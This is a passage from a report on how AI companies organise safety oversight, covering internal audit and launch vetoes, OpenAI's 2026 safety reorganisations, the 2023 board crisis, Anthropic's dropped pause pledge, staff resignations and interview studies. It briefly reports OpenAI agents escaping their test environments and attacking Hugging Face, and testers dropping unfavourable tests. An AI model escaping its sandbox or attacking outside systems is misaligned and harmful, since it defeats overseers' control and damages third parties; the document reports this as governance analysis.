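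The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Most directors work part-time and, without internal audit, would depend on what executives choose to tell them. The chief risk officer would tell the directors how dangerous Kestrel was, and the head of audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment. The European code of practice calls for a similar set of roles.

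Kestrel's release might go like this. Eight weeks before the launch, the research lead reports that the model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and proposes monitoring customers' accounts as the safeguard. The risk managers ask why nobody tested what a patient criminal could do with a hundred attempts. A compliance lawyer notices that the company's published framework requires an attack-code detector, which does not exist yet. The research lead thinks monitoring will be enough, but the chief risk officer disagrees and tells both the chief executive and the risk committee.

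Meanwhile, an internal auditor has been sitting in on meetings, interviewing the testers and comparing drafts of their report. She finds that the team dropped two tests after bad results. One tester tells her in confidence that his manager asked for this. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive such complaints, since employees may trust it more than a department that answers to management. The auditor tells the audit committee that the safety report is unreliable, which she can do without deciding whether Kestrel is safe. The board can then order the chief executive to wait.

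Schuett's auditor is independent but can't block a launch, so her warning would come too late if the board next met after the launch. A company could fix this by requiring the chief risk officer to sign off on every launch, or by making a launch wait until the board had dealt with any objection. The auditor would be a poor choice to sign off, because she would later have to audit a decision she had approved.

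Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines of defense reduce risk, although most listed companies use them. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. He cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Those perceptions may be wrong, and Schuett cautions that findings from other industries might not apply to AI companies.

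### The cost of blocking too much

A reviewer who loses nothing when a launch is delayed may block too many launches. A veto could make safety staff even more cautious, because if Kestrel caused a disaster, everyone would know who had approved it.

Suppose a month's delay would cost $20 million, including the benefits that customers lose, and a disaster would cost $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points, because 0.4% of $5 billion is $20 million. A reviewer who is responsible only for preventing disasters might insist on the delay even if it lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, while a product manager who is responsible only for the release date might refuse it even if it lowered the chance by 3 points. It seems sensible to leave the choice to an executive who is responsible for both.

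But executives would not feel the two costs equally. The company would bear much of the $20 million, while most of the $5 billion would fall on people outside it. Nobody would know the true probabilities, so people would argue over whether the reduction was 0.01 points or 3. An executive who wanted to launch would find the lower figure easier to believe.

Schuett accepts that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors might still have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed release can be expensive, but it only partly supports his argument,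 because an auditor might not have caught Bard's mistakes and investors may also punish a company that is always late.

A company could limit the damage from an overcautious reviewer by narrowing the veto. The veto might apply only to the most severe harms and expire after 30 days unless the board renewed it. The company could also require the reviewer to explain in writing what the delay would achieve and whom it would hurt. But a narrow veto would not help the responsible AI team, whose finding about Kestrel's mistakes in Bengali would still be only advice.

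Reviewers may also block the wrong things because they are further from the work. Critics of the three lines model say that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the people who take the risks, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. Schuett adds that few candidates know both AI and auditing. An independent team would need unrestricted access to test results, and it would have to compete with research managers to hire engineers good enough to interpret them.

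### Who can take the veto away

A chief executive who grants a veto can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development by rewriting its own policy. Managers can also weaken a veto without withdrawing it, by appointing a risk officer who rarely objects, cutting her staff or sending her the test results two days before the launch. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends outside auditors and independent testers as a further check.

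The board could protect the risk officer by appointing her for a fixed term and setting her budget, so that the chief executive could not dismiss her. But the board's membership can change, as it did at OpenAI, where several of the directors who had helped dismiss Altman in 2023 left the board when he returned. A risk officer who had relied on them would have needed to win over their successors.

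A legal requirement would be harder for a company to undo. Schuett does not want to rely on companies to set up internal audit voluntarily and thinks governments may eventually have to require it. California and New York have so far left companies to decide who can stop a release. A law could protect the risk officer's term and access to information. But legislators would have to decide in advance which risks justify a veto, while AI companies rewrite their own thresholds every year or two.

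A veto may be worth having even if managers can abolish it, because taking a published power away from a named official would be much harder to do quietly than denying a team resources. OpenAI's executives could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for chips one at a time, and Leike's complaint became public only after he had resigned.

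## The case for placing safety work inside engineering

People who favour embedding would put Kestrel's alignment researcher on the training team, under its managers, instead of giving her a veto over the launch. They know those managers would set her pay, but they think the company would gain more from her early, practical advice than it would lose by making her less independent.

The researcher asked the engineers to cut Kestrel's internet connection only after they had written the training plan. If she had helped write it, she might have known that Kestrel used the connection only to download free software packages. Copying the packages to a local server would have let Kestrel train offline, and would have taken two engineers three days instead of four engineers two weeks. The engineers would have had much less reason to refuse.

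A central team can also become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, as TNW argued when it covered OpenAI's changes in August 2026. The central team writes an assessment of Kestrel and sends it to a committee. The engineers assume the risk is now the central team's job, but that team cannot change the model. A security specialist who worked with the engineers could alter the training data the same week. TNW added that many security organisations had moved in this direction and called it an improvement, though it named none.

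Separation may also sour relations between the two groups. After OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, several AI safety experts told Holmes, for an article in The Information, that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic.

### Who should weigh the risk against the benefit

Supporters of embedding would leave the final decision to an executive who answers for the whole company, because withholding a model can also do harm. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that when models became good at hacking, there was an instinct to "restrict access massively", and that defenders lost time as a result.

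Brockman's argument depends on attackers getting similar tools soon anyway. In August he had written that models anyone can download were only months behind the best ones in cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If so, a company that withholds a model for six months may use up most of the time defenders could have had an advantage. Brockman tried OpenAI's software on his own website, where it found thirteen security problems in about fifteen minutes and then spent roughly an hour working on fixes.

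A safety team that is held responsible only for attacks might overlook websites left unrepaired. But OpenAI earns money when more people use its models, and Brockman runs its product business, so he also has commercial reasons to want wide access. Safety staff with a veto could accept his argument and approve early access for vetted defenders.

Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", which suggests another argument for embedding safety staff in engineering. If a research leader cannot train the next model until its safeguards are good enough, she has a selfish reason to give safety staff the engineers and chips they need. The Superalignment team could not offer a similar benefit to the executives who refused its requests. But the incentive works only if the leader cannot lower the standard for safeguards, since that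 would be easier than meeting it.

### Complaints about the advice itself

Some technical leaders think that safety staff worry about the wrong things. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote of the urgent need to control AI systems much smarter than people. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X that the field first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike's concern to a demand in 1925 for urgent work on controlling airliners that fly near the speed of sound. LeCun argued that engineers made jets safe through decades of careful refinement after they knew how to build them. If he is right, safety staff should work on current systems, alongside the engineers who are refining them.

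Events since then have weakened the complaint that such harms are speculative. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which might have sounded far-fetched as a warning in 2024. LeCun's comparison also assumes that the harm from early failures will be bearable while engineers learn from them, as it was with aircraft.

Engineers may also find the advice too vague to follow. In 2023 a former member of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team told the newsletter Platformer that colleagues would read the company's principles for responsible AI and not know how to apply them. The team's job was to show them. An engineer will find it easier to act on an instruction to halve Kestrel's error rate in Bengali than on one to make Kestrel fair to all users. Someone who works on the product can write such specific instructions more easily, but the Microsoft team did similar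 work as a separate group.

Advisers also don't bear the consequences if their advice delays or breaks a product. Brockman told Stratechery that "throwing advice over the fence" was different from having "gone through the pain". He was talking about computer chips, which OpenAI had started to design after years of advising chipmakers. The same reasoning would apply to a safety researcher who has never had to keep a training run on schedule.

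None of these remarks includes an example of safety advice that wasted an engineer's time. An unnamed source went further in August 2026, telling Axios that people saw the recent departures from OpenAI as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. But the departures included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer as well as the heads of ethics and safety, so it is unclear which leaders the source meant.

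### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI had already moved its safety teams closer to research before July. Sam Altman told staff he would stop directly overseeing safety and security so he could concentrate on raising money and building data centres. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of reporting by The Information.

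In July, Chen merged the safety and research teams under one leader. In a memo to staff, which Zeff obtained for Wired, he put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, then vice president of research and head of alignment. She took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His work included training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Wired's report did not say whether he objected to the new structure. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July.

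Chen gave two reasons for the change. His memo said that faster training and shorter release cycles had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". For example, a three-week safety review takes up an eighth of a 24-week release cycle but half of a six-week one. At the faster pace, a separate team would still be reviewing one model while engineers were finishing the next, unless it started much earlier.

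In a statement to Wired, Chen also said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". But critics argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving*. The outlet counted the move as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

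Both predictions could come true. Jain's staff might hear about a training plan months earlier but find it harder to object to the launch, because Glaese is also responsible for the research. An objection that Glaese rejected would probably have to get past Chen before it reached Altman. This complicates the argument that the executive responsible for the whole company should weigh the risks, since two research executives would already have weighed them for him.

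OpenAI's slowdown in August does not show which prediction was right. TNW noted at the time that the company had not said who made the decision, and a company with almost any structure might have become more cautious after a public disaster like the attack on Hugging Face. A better sign of early influence would be a sacrifice that safety staff persuaded the company to make before anything had gone wrong.

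The change may also have disrupted the work it was supposed to improve. According to Axios, Wired later described a messy reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models, which happened while the company was finding that those models had escaped their test environments. An embedded researcher relies on engineers who know her and trust her judgement, and each reshuffle may force her to build that trust again with different engineers.

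### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another role in its research organisation in 2024. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team.

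In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team preparing for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

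OpenAI then denied part of the story. A spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and said it understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it. TNW added the denial to its article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

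The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different kinds of risk. Neither disputes that Scandinaro moved within OpenAI to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. It is unclear whether the specialists still form one team, with shared plans and meetings, or whether the team's name now covers people who work in separate groups and have only Jain in common.

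That could make a difference if a danger involves two subjects. For example, Kestrel might help a criminal break into a company that makes DNA to order and switch off the software that screens for dangerous sequences. The cyber specialists might rate this as an ordinary break-in. The biology specialists might never test Kestrel, because it was built to write software. A single team would have a better chance of noticing the connection. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, Jain would have to notice it herself or make sure that her specialists compared notes.

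TNW also worried about accountability, because when one named team judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level, regulators and employees knew whom to question afterwards. It complained that OpenAI had not identified the senior staff who now made that judgement. OpenAI partly answered this in its denial by naming Jain as the manager of those staff.

The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence for either side. Brockman wrote in August that it showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The Preparedness team still had its own head when the attack happened, so the reported breakup at the end of July cannot explain the mistake. The mistake is also weak evidence against a truly independent team, though a supporter of embedding might say that the specialist team had failed. That team seems to have been under research management already, if The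 Information was right that safety had moved to Chen.

Engineers also missed the danger. They knew the system well but did not check it in time. Brockman told Stratechery that early in 2026 OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to build the most secure sandbox (a sealed environment for running software safely) they could. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to look for holes in its sandboxes before the attack. Brockman conceded that the company could perhaps have acted a couple of months sooner, but said weaker models would have achieved much less.

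### Other teams that companies broke up

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, sometimes listed with these changes, had a different job. Altman announced it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that February. Joshua Achiam, its leader, became chief futurist and left the company in July. According to TechCrunch, a spokesperson attributed the closure to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The spokesperson's explanation did not include a claim that the seven would have more influence in their new teams.

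OpenAI has also closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, has said that other teams continue some of the closed teams' research and that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That number makes it hard to argue that OpenAI gave up on safety work when it closed the teams, but it doesn't show how often those 200 people change a decision.

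Microsoft gave embedding ethics work in product teams as a reason for shrinking its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported that Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in a reorganisation in October 2022, leaving about seven, and laid off the rest in March 2023. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, had told the team that more of the work would move into the product groups and that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, a central department that it kept.

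The staff whom Microsoft moved to product groups could at least try to influence products, unlike those it laid off. A company can describe both transfers and layoffs as putting responsibility where the work happens, so it helps to ask how many of the original staff still do the same job a year later.

Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members joined the generative AI product group and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the people it had moved would continue to support that work across the company. But their new managers had products to finish, and Meta's promise left open how much time each person could spend on responsible AI.

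### Telling earlier influence from weaker resistance

After a company embeds its safety staff, arguments at launch reviews may become rarer. Executives could take this as proof that engineers now fix problems early, but safety staff may have stopped objecting because their managers want to launch. The invented figures below show how a company could tell which has happened.

| Count for one model | Before embedding | After, if advice has more influence | After, if staff resist less |
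|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requests in the first half of development | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Early requests that engineers carried out | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Objections at the launch review | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Serious problems that outsiders found in the finished model | 6 | 2 | 9 |

The number of objections at launch falls from 12 to 3 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The early requests are more informative if the company also records how much work and computing time each one took. Engineers might carry out 18 requests because all of them were trivial. One request that took two weeks of computing time would be stronger evidence of influence than a dozen changes to the wording of a warning.

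The outsiders' findings matter most, since safety staff might raise fewer objections only because the model is safer. The outsiders would need to apply the same tests before and after the change, but a more capable model might still have more problems for reasons unrelated to the reporting line. A large company could reduce this difficulty by embedding safety staff in half its projects first and comparing those projects with the rest.

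Chen's memo and Brockman's statements, as the press reported them, explain why integration ought to help but include no such figures. OpenAI discovered failures when its employees used a long-running model, which supports the view that a company should not rely on a check just before launch. But an independent team could also have watched employees use the model, so the case does not settle whether OpenAI's testers should report to the head of research.

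Even a company that wanted to publish such figures would have trouble collecting them. An embedded researcher may do her best work by talking an engineer out of a risky design before either of them has written anything down. The company would then have no request to count, and she would have no record of that work for her performance review.

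## The case that no internal arrangement can hold against competition

People who argue about reporting lines assume that a company can follow good advice once its leaders have heard it. Some critics doubt this, because a company that stops development alone falls behind competitors that continue.

If Kestrel's developer delays the launch for three months to build the attack-code detector, a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. Customers who need a coding tool now will sign a year's contract with the rival, which can spend the money on chips and on hiring the developer's best engineers. The chief executive can foresee this before she decides, as can the directors and a risk officer who owns shares in the company. One of them will then find a reason why the rule doesn't apply to Kestrel, or propose changing it. The rule may have lasted for years until then, but only because following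 it had never hurt the business much.

This can happen even if nobody is greedy. Imagine a risk officer who owns no shares and cares only about preventing attacks. She puts the chance that criminals will use Kestrel for a disastrous attack this year at 2%. If Kestrel is late, she expects customers and criminals to use the rival's model instead, and she puts the chance of disaster from that model at 3%. In this hypothetical case, she should approve the launch. But she can't inspect the rival's safeguards, and everyone around her has a reason to think badly of them. If the true figure for the rival's model is 1%, her approval has made a disaster more likely. The rival's risk officer may be reasoning the same way about Kestrel.

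### Three beliefs that narrow what ethics staff ask for

Competition can also affect advice before anyone can reject it. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Most had strong technical backgrounds, and all but two led teams or had ethics in their job description. The paper found that these people worked within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley, each of which limited what they could ask for.

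One belief is that technology can solve social problems. Staff who accept it tend to ask for checklists, toolkits and software that measures bias. A management consultant told the researchers that a company would have no issue with its AI if it chose its data well, checked it for fairness and kept proper records. At Kestrel's developer, this belief would help someone who wants an attack-code detector, which engineers know how to build, but not a colleague who thinks the company should not sell the model to the public at all, since no tool would address her objection.

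Another belief is that the technology industry is a meritocracy, so the people who have succeeded in it are the best judges of its problems. Engineers could dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic, and colleagues could ignore legislators who got a detail wrong. Ethics staff could ask for training courses and codes of conduct to help engineers judge well. They would have had more trouble asking the company to let outsiders, such as the people a product might hurt, make some of those judgements. Metcalf and colleagues add that this arrangement lets the company blame an individual, instead of its own structure, when something goes wrong.

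The third belief, that the market is the proper judge of a product, comes closest to the argument about competition. A senior research leader said that staff would skip any ethics process they saw as "a massive roadblock that adds no value", because nobody could make them follow it. An executive worried that a company would put itself at a disadvantage by obeying rules that did not really exist. Ethics staff therefore tried to make requests that would not hurt profits, or presented ethics as a way to avoid expensive scandals. That leaves them with little argument against a harm that is profitable and unlikely to cause a scandal.

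The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and they covered ethics staff, not people who test models for catastrophic risks. The interviews also cannot show how many requests were never made. Some of the narrowing was deliberate, since engineers are more likely to help with a problem they recognise as technical. In a follow-up, Moss and Metcalf (2020) concluded that the job of such staff was to navigate these tensions without resolving them.

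### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more formal authority than any ethics team. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors or employees. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed him and removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day.

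The investors had no vote, but they could offer money and jobs. Several spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. By Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. It was also ready to hire their colleagues.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees admired Altman, and they also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

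The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. The old board won two concessions in the deal, which were that Altman and Brockman would not immediately get their seats back and that Altman would accept an investigation into the events. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

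Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. The crisis shows how that pressure can work, because the directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had left, they would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Even directors willing to accept that had reason to hesitate if the research would continue elsewhere.

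On a second reading, the directors were more to blame. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that they had acted in haste, without warning important partners or carrying out a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The directors asked the staff to give up a popular leader and perhaps a fortune without explaining why. If they had set out their evidence, they might have kept the support of some of the 700.

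The crisis may not have been about safety. In its summary of the investigation, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and denied that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had caused it. But the company published only a summary, and Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If directors can't trust what they are told about safety, that is a safety problem even if they don't object to a particular model.

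So the crisis is good evidence that a board will struggle to dismiss a chief executive whom both staff and investors want to keep. It is weaker evidence that a board would struggle to impose a three-month delay, because employees who would resign over Altman's dismissal might still have accepted a late product.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened its safety rule without a revolt. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the pledge originally allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened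 the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) closely matches the argument about competition. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it removed the pledge before the pledge had stopped a model.

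Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would produce clear evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards that future models might need looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers.

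Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He did not believe that his colleagues had made unreasonable judgements so far, but he was describing the bias that Schuett expected in companies that apply their own safety frameworks.

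Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and thinks it will do more to reduce risk. He also wrote that he did not believe a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. Because he helped to invent such policies, his statement gives clear support to the third view.

The new policy still promises to delay in some cases, depending on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A model is highly capable if it could, for example, compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Suppose a successor to Kestrel met that test and needed six months of safety work. If every rival were a year behind, a developer under these rules would have to wait the full six months.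 If a rival caught up after two months, this duty to wait would end with four months of work left. Anthropic must also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires more agreement than before in one respect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve risk assessments together. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

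Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Competition does not obviously rule out such a promise.

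### Coxon's and Zarkesh's criticisms

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

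Two of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly replied to Coxon. Both largely agreed with him, and neither disputed his account of the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and stressed that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

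Shaya Zarkesh had left Anthropic a week or two earlier. He had joined in October 2024 to train Claude to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), an open letter published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he described how good intentions could lead a company to loosen its principles. He argued that employees who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise that keeps it there easier to justify.

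As evidence, Zarkesh traced a change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh listed the dropped pledge among the safety policies that had given way to competition. He also mentioned Anthropic's more recent decision, later reversed, to end zero data retention, an option under which it does not store business customers' exchanges with its models.

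His most original point is that Anthropic has a reason to go on distrusting its competitors, because it justifies its speed partly by that distrust. Zarkesh found that the better he thought of other companies, the less comfortable he felt about his own work. If he is right, the risk officer who put the danger from a rival's model at 3% should ask how she arrived at that number, since she may never have had to defend it to anyone who works for the rival.

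Zarkesh's letter is one former employee's judgement, and he gives no example of a manager rejecting a safety recommendation. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. Anthropic still justifies staying at the frontier with the argument it made in February, that pausing alone would leave the field to others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since conceded that companies may need to limit AI's role in designing its own successors, though he did not say what the limit should be. He was replying to rival executives, not to Zarkesh. According to Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând la liberul arbitru în favoarea AI*, the company had meanwhile told investors in its share prospectus that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next.

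At Anthropic, at least, people's job titles are a poor guide to which side of this dispute they take. Coxon and Zarkesh had helped to make the models more capable and did not work mainly on safety. Karnofsky, whose job was the safety policy, led the removal of the pledge. Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's alarm but stayed. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, left shortly before the policy changed and wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that Sharma gave almost no specifics.

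### Restraint under competition

The argument goes too far if it implies that no company will ever stop, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 while competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. Both paused after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, when continuing also looked likely to hurt their business, and neither stopped everything. Nolan reported that OpenAI started training a more powerful model on 28 August.

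Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons are a less dramatic but perhaps better example. The company switched them on in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. They include filters that block dangerous requests but also annoy honest customers whose requests look similar. Staff in many departments had to fit the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, decide which customers to exempt and ensure that partners selling Claude used them too. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without a policy much like the one it had, because busy colleagues with other priorities would have neglected the work, though he is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

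Anthropic kept these filters and gave up the pledge to pause. It described the cost of the filters as reasonable, whereas a pause might have lasted for years. That suggests a company's internal rules can survive competition if they don't burden the company too much. Companies may accept heavier burdens than the public record indicates because, as Metcalf and colleagues observe, they rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

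Many people who accept the argument about competition want rules that bind every company at once. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A rule that delayed Kestrel and its rival equally would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping alone, provided no foreign competitor could ignore it. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning commits it to pushing harder for such rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated leaked in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

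Outside rules would still depend on capable people inside the companies. A law can require Kestrel's developer to publish a risk report, but a regulator reading it may not know that the testers had only two days, or that one test was far too easy. Karnofsky thinks policies like Anthropic's work mainly because employees take them seriously, since a company could technically comply with a perfunctory report. He also found that policymakers were much more willing to require a practice that some company already followed. Safety staff who persuade one developer to adopt a filter may therefore make it more likely that legislators will require the others to adopt it.

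An agreement between companies would need such people too. Zarkesh welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text after their main training, because companies could use them as a shared measure of how fast they are progressing. But he cautioned that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, that it might happen to favour OpenAI, and that even outside evaluators would face ambiguous cases. A company could also keep its published figure within the agreed limit while making the model far more capable through later training, and the engineers running that training would be among the first to know.

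## What interview studies show about advice from staff with little power

Few of the people who ask an AI company to change a product have a veto or a co-founder to argue for them. Since 2019, five groups of researchers have interviewed employees who work on responsible AI and the product managers they try to persuade. The employees could often measure a problem but had much more trouble getting it fixed.

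### Whom the researchers interviewed

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is the earliest of these studies and draws on interviews from late 2019. Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed mainly ethics staff a few years later. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu looked for people who called themselves advocates of responsible AI, whether or not it was their job. Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) and published the final version in June 2026.

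| Study | Interviews | People interviewed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | People with responsible AI projects at 19 organisations, mostly in the US | A workshop at a machine learning conference |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | People doing practical ethics work at eight companies, all based in the US | None |
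| Duran and colleagues | 22 | Advocates of responsible AI, 16 of them at one company | None |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 | US product managers who use generative AI or build it into products | A survey of 303 people in product jobs |

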